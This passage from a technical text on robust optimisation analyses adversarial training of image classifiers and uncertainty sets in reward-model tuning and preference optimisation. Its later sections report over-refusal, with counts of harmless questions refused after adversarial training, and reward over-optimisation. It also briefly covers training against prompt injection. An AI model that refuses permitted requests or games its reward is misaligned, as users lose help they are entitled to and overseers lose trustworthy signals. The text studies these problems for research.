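If no weight can exceed 1 in size, the best choice is wᵢ = 1 for every feature with μᵢ above ε and wᵢ = 0 for every feature with μᵢ below ε. The table covers three features with averages of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Radius ε | Best weights | Guaranteed average margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.15 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Each weight jumps from 1 to 0, as the investor's share did in the first section. When ε exceeds 0.5, the adversary can shift every class average to zero. This is the no-signal condition from the section on linear programs, and the best model then gives every image the same output.

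The features can also disappear all at once. Suppose ε instead limits the Euclidean norm of the change, and the weights have a Euclidean norm of at most 1. The best weights are then proportional to the averages when ε is below 0.55, the norm of the vector of averages, and all zero when ε is above 0.55.

### When the best linear classifier is constant

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, prove a similar result for three or more classes. In their model, class k has the score wₖ·x, with no constant term, and the classifier turns the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax formula. The loss on an image of class y is

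log( 1 + the sum over the other classes j of exp((wⱼ − w_y)·x) ).

If all the weights are zero, the worst-case loss is log K for every input, where K is the number of classes. By the theorem, zero weights minimise the worst-case loss beyond some perturbation radius, so the best classifier is constant.

One of their illustrations shows how this happens with a single example, x = 1, and a single weight θ. The loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), so training without perturbations makes θ more and more negative. When x can be perturbed by up to ε, the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)). At ε = 0.6, this loss still falls as θ becomes more negative. At ε = 1.2, it rises in both directions from θ = 0, so zero is the optimal weight.

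The theorem is correct, but the radius given in its proof doesn't establish it. Liu and colleagues set the limit at

( log(K − 1) − (wₘ − w_y)·x ) / ‖wₘ − w_y‖,

where m is the class whose weights differ most from those of the correct class. This depends on the weights and goes to infinity as they shrink towards zero, so it doesn't give one radius that works for all of them. A simpler argument does. If ε is at least the size of x, nature can change x into an input of all zeros. Every score is then zero and the loss is log K whatever the weights are. A radius equal to the size of the largest training input is therefore always enough.

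When the classes are equally common and pixel values have no limits, the exact threshold is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the class averages. At that radius, shifting all the images in each class by the same amount can make the class averages coincide. Because the loss is a convex function of the input, its average is then at least log K for any weights. At smaller radii, some non-zero weights keep the worst-case average loss below log K. In the three-feature example, the class averages are (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and (−0.5, −0.2, −0.1), so the threshold is again 0.5.

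The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, because their loss isn't convex in the weights. But some of the deep networks that Liu and colleagues trained at large radii still became constant classifiers.

### Accurate classifiers beyond the threshold

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) showed that linear classifiers trained well beyond this threshold can still classify unperturbed data accurately. The two classes were normally distributed, with means of μ = 1 and −1 in each of 100 features. At radii of 1.5, 2 and 4, accuracy on unperturbed data reached 100% after about ten passes over the training data. At a radius of 10, it averaged between 80% and 90% for two loss functions and swung between 0% and 100% during training for a third.

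The cause is the way gradient descent moves around the solution. For the simplest of the loss functions, each step of size s changes a weight w by

s(yx − ε·sign(w)).

The average of yx is μ. When ε is above μ, a positive weight therefore falls by s(ε − μ) per step on average, and a negative one rises by s(ε + μ). The upward steps are larger, so the weight needs fewer of them and spends more of its time above zero. In the long run the movements cancel out, which means that the weight is positive for a share

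½(1 + μ/ε)

of all steps. For μ = 1 this is 83% at ε = 1.5 but only 52.5% at ε = 20. With one feature, any positive weight gives the best possible classifier of unperturbed data, because only the sign of the weight affects the prediction.

Accuracy therefore depends on the step at which training stops. In a test with one feature and ε = 20, Hayes reports an accuracy of 84.06%, almost the highest possible (84.13%). If training had stopped on a negative weight, accuracy would have been about 16%. With many features, the signs partly average out, which makes a good result more likely.

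This doesn't contradict the constant-classifier theorem, because the weights keep circling the predicted solution, zero, at a distance that shrinks with the step size. The classifiers are not robust either. With one feature, a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 1.5, a classifier with a positive weight is right in 31% of cases under the worst perturbation, while a constant classifier is right in 50%. Hayes makes no claim about robustness and reports that the effect doesn't extend to realistic images. A deep network trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 127/255 or 255/255 never exceeded 10% accuracy, the same as guessing.

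### Training that stalls although a solution exists

Early attempts to train neural networks at large radii often failed well below any such limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) reports that on MNIST the loss did not decrease during training when ε was above about 0.35. Changing the network, optimiser, learning rate or attack settings made little difference.

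They then took a network trained at 0.3 and trained it for five more passes at 0.4. This time the loss fell, and the network classified 90% of test images correctly under attack at 0.4, compared with 15% for a network trained only at 0.3. A schedule that started at zero and raised ε by 0.01 on each pass reached 91%. Both networks still classified 98% of unperturbed images correctly. So a good network for ε = 0.4 existed, but the algorithm had failed to find it from a random start. Starting from a network trained on unperturbed images didn't help.

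Liu and colleagues give two reasons why the start of training matters. Networks usually begin with weights near zero, where the output hardly depends on the input. At large ε the gradients there are small, so the network leaves this region slowly or not at all. Small networks can also become stuck permanently. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and adversarial training favours zero outputs because perturbations don't affect them. If every unit in one layer outputs zero for every training image, later layers receive no information about the image and earlier layers receive no gradient.

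Large radii also make it harder for the weights to settle at the end of training. A tiny change in the weights can switch the worst perturbation to a completely different one, which makes the gradient jump and keeps the weights bouncing around. In the one-weight example, the slope of the worst-case loss at θ = 0 jumps from ½(1 − ε) to ½(1 + ε), a difference of ε. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients late in training grew with ε.

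Their remedy is also to raise ε gradually. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, this reduced the error under the attack used in training from 8.6% to 6.6%. Their network had also trained successfully with ε held constant at 0.4, so the stall at 0.35 depends on the network and its settings. The same networks had errors of 19.6% and 16.8% under an attack that searches without using gradients, so measured robustness also depends on the attack.

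The case for warm starts is weaker on CIFAR-10. Shaeiri and colleagues report that the training loss also stayed high at larger radii on this dataset and that gradual schedules didn't produce good networks, so they started from a network trained at 8/255. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

| Training radius | No attack | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Attack at 32/255 |
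|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

The network trained at 32/255 does only slightly better than guessing at that radius and has lost most of its accuracy on unperturbed images. Later tests by Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, suggest that much of the gain at 16/255 came from giving up accuracy on unperturbed images. When they tuned each method to keep that accuracy at about 80%, warm-started networks scored 17.8% under a strong attack at 16/255, compared with 18.2% for ordinary adversarial training.

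### A limit no algorithm can pass

At a radius of 0.5, an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Accuracy under the worst perturbation therefore can't exceed the share of the most common class, which is about 11% for the MNIST test images, regardless of the network or how long it is trained. If the K classes are equally common, the average loss under the worst perturbation is at least log K, so no network can do better than one that gives the same output for every image.

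Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network that seemed to classify 80% of MNIST test images correctly at a radius of 0.5. An attack with smaller steps lowered the figure to 30%, and one that used the gradients differently lowered it to between 14% and 20%, still above the highest accuracy possible at that radius. The network had seemed more robust than it was because the attack used for the inner maximisation in training missed the worst perturbations. Stronger attacks hardly changed the results for the network trained at a radius of 0.4.

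The data determine how quickly accuracy has to fall as ε approaches the limit. Shaeiri and colleagues consider images whose pixels are all either black or white. A perturbation below 0.5 can't hide which of the two a pixel was, so a classifier can recover the original image by rounding. The best achievable accuracy therefore stays the same until ε reaches 0.5, then drops to chance. MNIST images are mostly black and white, which may be why training at ε = 0.4 is possible.

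When the classes are overlapping normal distributions, the best achievable accuracy falls gradually as perturbations grow. Suppose two equally common classes have the same standard deviation σ in every direction, their centres are 4σ apart, and ε limits the total size of the perturbation. The lowest possible error is 2.3% without perturbations, 16% at ε = σ, 31% at 1.5σ and 50% at 2σ, which is half the distance between the centres. The proof assumes that the best classifier has a continuous boundary. The same straight boundary is best at every ε below 2σ, so training with the wrong ε in that range does no harm in this case.

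*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) uses a formula that explains why a constant classifier has the lowest error under attack once the perturbation size ε is large enough. For two classes, the error under attack is the ordinary error plus the share of examples that are correctly classified but lie within ε of the decision boundary. This share grows with ε. A constant classifier has no boundary, so its error under attack equals its ordinary error, which is the share of the rarer class if it always predicts the more common one. Morris and Murray also prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the best robust classifiers converge to the best ordinary one as ε goes to zero.

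For real images, the unavoidable error depends on which perturbation regions overlap. If allowed perturbations can turn a picture of a bird and a picture of a plane into the same image, no classifier can be guaranteed to get both right, and the probabilities of a correct answer on the two can add up to at most 1. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) apply the same constraint to every set of images from different classes whose regions share a common point, then use linear programming to find the highest average probability of a correct answer.

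With three equally likely images from three different classes, the best accuracy of a classifier that randomises depends on more than whether each pair of perturbation regions overlaps. If each pair overlaps but the three regions have no common point, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible classes in each overlap is right half the time. If all three regions share a point, an adversary can move any of the images there, and the classifier is right only a third of the time. A classifier that doesn't randomise is right a third of the time in both cases. In practice, including overlaps among more than two regions made little difference at moderate perturbation sizes. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 3 on the total change, there were 3 million overlapping sets of three images and 10 million of four, but including them didn't raise the lower bound on the error.

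Trained networks have error rates far above these bounds. Dai and colleagues calculated the exact optimum for planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images of each. At a radius where the lowest possible error was close to zero, adversarial training couldn't reduce the error much below 60%, while guessing among three classes gives 67%. Larger networks helped only slightly. Dai and colleagues also examined certified models, whose robustness is mathematically proven. With all ten classes, the lowest possible error was zero at each of the radii below.

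| Dataset | Limit on total change | Error of best certified model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% |

The usual CIFAR-10 radius lets each of an image's 3,072 colour values change by up to 8/255, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74. This is below 2, so the zero found at a distance of 2 also applies, and overlap between the training images can't explain why networks fail at 8/255.

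However, the gap overstates how much better a usable classifier could be. The bounds are for a fixed set of training images, which an ideal classifier could memorise, and a larger sample would contain more overlaps. Dai and colleagues do not establish how much of the gap comes from the networks and how much from the training algorithm. The lowest possible error is also less certain at larger radii, because its upper estimate rises sharply once the radius reaches about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10.

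### Perturbations that change the true class

All these calculations assume that a perturbed image keeps its original label, which can be wrong at large radii. On CIFAR-10, people can't see perturbations of 8/255. At 16/255, some perturbations change the apparent class, but not all. Addepalli and colleagues show a picture of a frog that looks partly like a deer after a perturbation of this size. Adversarial training still treats "frog" as the only correct answer, so the uncertainty set contains wrongly labelled examples. At 32/255, the changes are obvious and often alter what a person would call the picture, and Addepalli and colleagues consider robustness at that radius practically irrelevant.

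A model by Dimitris Tsipras and co-authors has been used to explain why robust networks in particular are vulnerable to label-changing perturbations. One feature equals the label (1 or −1) with probability, say, 90%. Many other features are only weakly related to the label. Each is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a small mean, which is α when the label is 1 and −α when it is −1. With 100 weak features and α = 0.2, the weak features alone classify 97.7% of unperturbed examples correctly. Perturbing each feature by 0.4 can reverse the sign of its mean, which reduces this accuracy to 2.3%. The strong feature still gives 90% accuracy at any radius below 1, so a robust classifier relies on it.

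An attack on the ordinary classifier changes the weak features, which a person would hardly notice, whereas an attack on the robust classifier has to change the strong feature, which stands for what people use to recognise the object. The more robust the network, the more its worst perturbations look like real changes of class. A network trained to ignore these perturbations can then wrongly give the same label when the object in the picture has changed.

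Addepalli and colleagues tested classifiers trained with standard methods on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 16/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for the original and the perturbed image. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Method and training radius | No attack | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
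|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 15.8 |
| Standard, 16/255 | 64.9 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.5 | 49.6 | 19.3 |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.3 | 35.6 | 10.1 |

Standard adversarial training still makes some progress when ε is doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. Accuracy under attacks of size 16/255 rises by 11 percentage points, but accuracy on unperturbed images falls by 16. With TRADES, doubling ε lowers accuracy on every measure, including under attacks of size 16/255.

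Their own method treats the two kinds of perturbation differently. It raises ε gradually and, once ε passes three quarters of its final value, alternates between two kinds of training step. In one, the search for a perturbation penalises visible differences from the original image, so the perturbed image should keep its class, and the network learns to give both images the same answer. In the other, the perturbation may change the class, so the target is a mixture of the network's predictions for the original image and for a more strongly perturbed version. This target doesn't require the network to keep predicting the original class.

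The resulting network classified 80.2% of unperturbed images correctly. At 16/255, it scored 29.6% against attacks that tend to preserve the class, compared with 27.2% for the best earlier method. Without the two special steps, accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 77.2%, but accuracy under the strongest attack at 16/255 rose from 22.7% to 24.9%. That rise isn't clearly an improvement, because the test counts "deer" as an error even when the attack has made a frog look like a deer. The method also uses the network's predictions in place of human labels, so it depends on those predictions already roughly matching what a person would see.

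The radius at which the class changes also varies between images. In the examples Addepalli and colleagues inspected, high-contrast images kept their apparent class even under large perturbations, while low-contrast images lost it at smaller ones. A single ε for the whole dataset can therefore allow changes that make some images' labels wrong while excluding harmless changes to others.

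## Language models and learned reward functions

A picture of a digit has one correct label, but most questions to a chatbot have many acceptable answers. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model scores each answer, and the gap between two scores gives the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other. Developers then tune the language model to produce answers with high scores. To stop the answers drifting too far, they usually subtract from the score β times the tuned model's KL divergence from the untuned model.

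A reward model's scores are only estimates, and tuning favours answers whose scores are too high. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual pattern, in which the score keeps rising during training while the answers' actual quality eventually falls. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and found that they gave the same answer widely different scores. They also simulated a choice between three answers in which the worst answer has the noisiest score. Tuning that ignored the noise had a 39% chance of leaving the model worse than before, compared with 0.15% for tuning that took it into account. Designers who take the worst case over several plausible rewards are trying to avoid this kind of mistake.

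### When the best choice is not to tune

Take one question with a fixed list of possible answers. Let r be the list of estimated rewards, and let d be the change in the answer probabilities from the untuned model to the tuned one. The estimated gain from tuning is r'd. If the true rewards can lie anywhere within a distance ρ of r, the earlier formula for an ellipsoid gives a guaranteed gain of

r'd − ρ‖d‖.

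The entries of d add up to zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the mean reward from every entry of r therefore leaves r'd unchanged. Call the resulting list s. Since s'd is at most ‖s‖‖d‖, the guaranteed gain is at most

(‖s‖ − ρ)‖d‖.

Once ρ reaches ‖s‖, no change has a positive guaranteed gain, so the best choice is not to tune. Below that radius, a small step in the direction of s has a positive guaranteed gain if the untuned model gives every answer nonzero probability.

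For rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the threshold is √2, about 1.41. This is the smallest radius at which the ball includes a list of equal rewards, the no-signal condition from the section on linear programs. The values in the table are for an untuned model that gives each answer a probability of one third.

| Radius ρ | Best probabilities | Estimated gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
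| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.79, 0.21, 0 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 1.4 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The usual KL penalty doesn't move this threshold, because for small changes in the probabilities the penalty is proportional to the square of the change, while the guaranteed gain is proportional to the change. But with the penalty, the probabilities gradually return to one third each as ρ approaches 1.41, instead of jumping there.

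Banerjee and colleagues use the same formula but give noisier rewards more weight in the distance. The threshold is then the highest attainable ratio of estimated gain to its standard deviation, like the Sharpe ratio in the portfolio problem. If the standard deviation is 3 for the first answer's reward and 1 for the others, the threshold falls from 1.41 to 0.86.

The experiments use a different penalty, which multiplies each answer's contribution to the KL penalty by the variance of its reward. This version has no threshold, but a strong penalty doesn't restore the untuned model either. Suppose the untuned model gives equal probability to two answers whose rewards have variances of 1 and 4. As the penalty grows, their optimal probabilities approach 74% and 26% respectively, whatever the estimated rewards are.

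The experiment tuned three language models, training 80 policies with the new penalty and 80 with the ordinary one in each setting. The new penalty consistently made the results less variable. This may be partly because a variance above 1 also strengthens the penalty, and a model that changes less tends to vary less. The experiment compared the two penalties at a fixed strength, so it can't reveal a threshold.

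### The shape of the set and the point of comparison

Suppose instead that each reward can be off by up to ρ, and that the designer maximises the worst-case average reward without comparing it with the untuned model's. In the worst case, every reward is ρ lower than estimated. The average is then also ρ lower, whatever probabilities the designer chooses, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice, however large ρ is.

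If gains are measured against the untuned model, the same uncertainty set again gives a threshold for ρ. In the worst case, rewards fall for answers that tuning has made more likely and rise for answers it has made less likely. Tuning stops being worthwhile once ρ reaches half the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, which is 1 in the example.

Such a baseline is useful because preferences between answers reveal only differences in reward, so an error that shifts every score equally is harmless. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) measures uncertainty relative to a reference for this reason. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, subtract the reward of reference answers to prevent excessive pessimism. Their method models reward as a weighted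 sum of features of the answer and assumes the worst weights within an ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid contains the all-zero weights, no change can guarantee a gain.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares maximising the worst-case reward with minimising the worst-case regret when the total change to the rewards is limited to a budget δ. Its formulas give these probabilities for rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

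| Budget δ | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.58, 0.33, 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 |

Under worst-case reward, the probabilities become exactly equal once δ passes 3, which is the sum of the differences between each reward and the lowest one. Under worst-case regret, they only approach equality as δ grows. Neither criterion refers to the untuned model, so extra caution moves the probabilities towards equality rather than back to the model's original behaviour. The theory's list of answers includes every possible text up to a maximum length, so a model that gave them all equal probability would produce gibberish.

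Wang and colleagues compared their regret method with worst-case reward and two ordinary methods on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using five random seeds per method. One reward model supplied the training scores, and a separate one measured the improvement. Each method's best average improvement was 1.43 for regret, 1.27 and 1.20 for the two ordinary methods, and 0.79 for worst-case reward. The methods performed much more alike when the training reward model was more accurate, agreeing with the separate model on 95.2% of pairs instead of 85.7%.

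They tried several budgets for the regret method but report no such sweep for worst-case reward, so its poor result doesn't show whether performance falls suddenly or gradually as the budget grows. The default budget, 40 for each group of 16 sampled answers, may have been too large. If the formula applied within a group, the rewards would have no effect on the best policy whenever their average was less than 2.5 above the lowest. But the method still improved the model by 0.79, so the rewards must have affected training at least some of the time.

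### Ensembles of reward models

In practice, the uncertainty set is often an ensemble of a few reward models, and the designer gives each answer the lowest of their scores. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), this helps prevent over-optimisation as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. But the members may all make the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that using different models or random seeds doesn't guarantee different errors.

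Taking the lowest score for each answer separately can also be too cautious. Suppose one reward model scores answers A, B and C at 2, 0 and 0.5, and another scores them at 0, 2 and 0.5. The lowest scores are 0, 0 and 0.5, so C is chosen. Yet a language model that gives A and B equally often has an average reward of 1 under either reward model. As with rectangular sets, taking separate minimums combines the worst parts of different models. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using one worst-case reward function for all the answers.

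Suppose the designer measures gains against the untuned model, and the worst case is taken over the reward functions in the uncertainty set or their weighted averages. If some weighted average gives every answer the same score, no change to the model guarantees a gain, so leaving it untuned is optimal under the min-max criterion. Two reward functions with exactly opposite scores are enough to meet this condition, because their equal-weight average scores every answer zero.

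*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) softens the min-max criterion by weighting the nominal reward by 0.4 and the worst case by 0.6. Its uncertainty set consists of three extra reward models. In the earlier three-answer example, where the uncertainty set is a ball, these weights would raise the no-tuning radius from 1.41 to 2.36.

Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance of the members' scores from their average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average, the minimum and the variance rule all come from the penalty form with KL divergence. The exact value of that form is −θ log E[exp(−R/θ)], where R is the score of a randomly chosen member. The variance rule approximates this value, and is exact when the scores are normally distributed. The table gives the exact value and the approximation for an answer that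 eight members score at 1 and two at −1.

| Weight θ | Exact value | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |
| approaching 0 | approaches −1 | falls without limit |

At θ = 0.1, the variance rule scores the answer far below the lowest score any member gives it. As θ falls further, the rule favours answers that the members score alike, even if they all score them poorly. The estimated rewards gradually stop mattering, except to break ties. Hahami and colleagues derive these results mathematically and don't test them on language models. They also point out that with five members, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

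In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an ensemble of five reward models improved the language model by 0.94 with the average score and by 1.00 with the variance rule. Both improvements were smaller than those from ordinary tuning with one reward model. The ensemble's members came from different, mostly small models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. Wang and colleagues left the minimum rule out of their main results.

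*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on a fixed dataset increases over-optimisation when training later continues on fresh answers. It models the damage as a smooth power of a conservatism coefficient, so the effect is gradual by assumption. This coefficient isn't the radius of an uncertainty set.

### Robust preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, tunes the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each pair has a margin m, equal to β times the amount by which tuning has raised the log-probability of the first answer relative to the second. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)) if people preferred the first answer and log(1 + exp(m)) if they preferred the second. The untuned model has a margin of zero, and therefore a loss of log 2, on every pair.

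*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats each preference as uncertain. If q is the estimated chance that people prefer the first answer, nature can choose any chance p for which

(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q).

When q is above ½, the worst-case p is q − √(ρq(1 − q)), and the best margin is log(p/(1 − p)). Once p can reach ½, the best margin is zero, because any other margin gives a loss above log 2 at p = ½. For q = 0.8, the best margin falls from 1.39 at ρ = 0 to 0.72 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.41 at ρ = 0.25, and it is zero from ρ = 0.56 onwards. For q = 0.6, it reaches zero at ρ = 0.042. Each pair therefore has its own no-tuning threshold, and as the radius grows, the pairs with q closest to ½ reach theirs first. In a real model, all the pairs affect the same weights, so these separate thresholds would probably merge into a gradual change.

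This set never changes a preference recorded as certain, since q(1 − q) is zero when q is 1. *TPO* (2026) instead uses a Wasserstein set for the preferences. It proves that the best margin, which can grow without limit in ordinary DPO, is bounded and shrinks as the radius grows. The loss of influence is gradual in this theory too.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a Wasserstein or KL ball around the distribution of the whole dataset as its uncertainty set. A large KL ball can make it impossible for tuning to lower the worst-case loss. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 judgements includes two people who disagreed about the same pair of responses. Once the radius reaches log 5,000, about 8.5, the ball includes a distribution that puts half the weight on each of their judgements. The average of the two losses is at least log 2 for any margin,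 and the untuned model's loss is already log 2 on every judgement, so no tuned model has a lower worst-case loss.

### Over-refusal after adversarial training

Developers also use adversarial training to make chatbots refuse disguised harmful requests. Searching through wordings is slow, so many methods instead change the numbers that represent the words inside the network, within a radius ε. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) changes the network's internal activations, then tests its general knowledge, conversational ability and willingness to answer harmless requests.

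For a language model, the uninformative solution is to refuse every request, much as an image classifier can give every picture the same label. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe under ordinary evaluation.

As with the overlapping pictures of a bird and a plane, the model can't refuse every perturbed version of a harmful request and still answer a harmless one that lies within ε of it. It might start refusing a question about how to kill a frozen computer program at a small radius, and a question about geography only at a much larger one. Refusals of harmless requests would therefore probably spread gradually as ε grows, even though each request has its own threshold.

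*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) counts refusals on 5,700 harmless exam questions. Version A of the training lowers the probability of harmful replies, and version B trains the model on pairs of safe and harmful replies.

| Model | Before | After version A | After version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 20 | not given |
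| Zephyr-7B | 0 | 217 | not given |

R2D2, an earlier method that searches through wordings, produced 308 refusals with Zephyr-7B, or 5.4% of the questions. Over-refusal therefore depends heavily on the model and the training loss. The counts don't cover a range of radii, so we can't tell from them whether over-refusal starts suddenly as the radius grows.

Later work adds little evidence on this point. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) keeps ε at 0.05 in all its experiments and instead relaxes the cut-offs in the training loss to preserve the models' usefulness. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a second uncertainty set, under which the hardest training examples can receive more weight. It reports fewer successful attacks, with a loss of usefulness similar to that of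 earlier methods.

*SecPO* (2026) varies the adversary's effort but keeps the radius fixed. It trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text it processes. In one version, when the number of steps in the adversary's search rose from five to ten, the share of successful attacks fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. However, scores also fell from 45.2% to 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and from 83.0% to 69.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

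This is a severe loss of ability, but the score is still above the little over 10% that guessing would give on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. Two settings are too few to distinguish a threshold from a gradual decline. Training on a fixed set of written attacks gave better protection than the longer search, reducing the attack success rate to 1.8%.

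## How to choose the size of the set

Many worst-case problems take little enough computation to solve at dozens of radii, and for some a formula gives the breakdown point directly.

### Checks before settling on a radius

In a linear control problem, the modeller checks that θI − C'PC is positive definite at every step. For uncertain gains in an ellipsoid, she compares the radius with ‖Σ^(−½)a₀‖. For a KL ball and a nonnegative cost, she checks whether exp(cost/θ) has a finite average under the nominal distribution for some θ. If no θ gives a finite average, reducing the radius will not help.

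She should then plot both the worst-case value and the decision against the radius, because a problem may show up in only one of them. When the strength of a correction was uncertain, only the worst-case value showed that breakdown was near. The investor's guaranteed gain, by contrast, fell smoothly while her decision jumped. The grid of radii must also be fine enough near zero to show early changes like those in the 150-asset portfolio.

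The last check is whether different data would lead to a different decision. The modeller can resample her data with replacement, re-estimating the nominal model and solving at the same radius each time. For the risk-averse investor from the first section, the best share is (m − ρ)/5 when the estimated return is m per cent. Suppose her estimate is 5% with a standard error of 2 points. At ρ = 3, estimates of 3%, 5% and 7% lead to shares of 0, 40% and 80%. At ρ = 9, she invests only if the estimate exceeds 9%, which happens in about 2% of resamples, so her decision hardly depends on the data.

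A decision can stay the same across resamples because the data strongly favour it, even if the set is not too large. For example, with an estimate of 20% and the same standard error, she would invest everything in almost every resample at ρ = 3. To tell whether the data or an oversized set is keeping the decision fixed, she can also try estimates well outside the resampled range and see how far the estimate must move before the decision changes.

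### Models that the data can't rule out

These checks show which radii are too large for the problem, but not which models are plausible. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, recommend using detection error probabilities to judge plausibility. The decision-maker then guards only against models that are hard to distinguish from the nominal one using the available data.

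Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, define the detection error probability using a test that picks whichever of two models makes the observed data more likely. The test has one error rate when the nominal model is true and another when the alternative is true, and the detection error probability is the average of the two. It is 50% for identical models and close to zero for models that are easy to tell apart from the data.

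Suppose there are T independent normal observations with a variance of 1, and the alternative shifts their mean by s. The test picks the alternative when the sample average is more than halfway towards it. The sample average has a standard deviation of 1/√T, so the halfway point is √T·s/2 standard deviations away, and the error probability is the normal tail beyond that point. With 100 observations and a shift of 0.256, the halfway point is 1.28 standard deviations away and the error rate is 10%. The KL divergence per observation is s²/2, or 0.033.

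The table applies a 10% rule to an investor whose asset has an estimated average return of 0.2 standard deviations above cash. She maximises her guaranteed return, so she invests only if the asset's average return is above cash in every model in the set.

| Observations | Largest shift admitted | KL divergence per observation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.513 | 0.131 | cash |
| 100 | 0.256 | 0.033 | cash |
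| 400 | 0.128 | 0.008 | invest |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.0003 | invest |

Four times as much data halves the shift that the set admits. But the rule can still give a radius so large that the solution is uninformative, and avoiding that here takes at least 165 observations. The solution also depends on the chosen error rate, for which Hansen and colleagues suggest only "a reasonable number". With 100 observations, this investor holds cash if she chooses a rate below 16% and invests everything if she chooses a higher one.

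In the penalty form, the modeller picks a θ, solves the problem and finds the worst-case model. She then simulates data from both models, counts how often the test picks the wrong one, and adjusts θ until the error rate reaches her target. In the control section's worked example, with random noise of variance 1 added, the error rate after 100 observations is roughly 7 or 8% at θ = 3 and about 1% at θ = 2.2.

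The same procedure fails with only ten observations. As θ falls towards the breakdown point of 2, the worst-case model approaches one in which each state is half the previous state plus noise, while in the nominal model each state is only noise. The test still picks the wrong model about 20% of the time, so no θ above 2 brings the error rate down to 10%. A program that keeps lowering θ without checking positive definiteness moves onto the false root of the Riccati equation.

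More data doesn't help if the breakdown point is a radius of zero. For the insurer's Pareto claims, nature can raise the average about a hundredfold by giving claims above 500,000 a probability of one in ten thousand. A sample of 100 claims has a 1% chance of including such a claim, so the detection error is almost 50%. With a million claims, nature can use a higher threshold and a smaller probability to raise the average just as much and be just as hard to detect.

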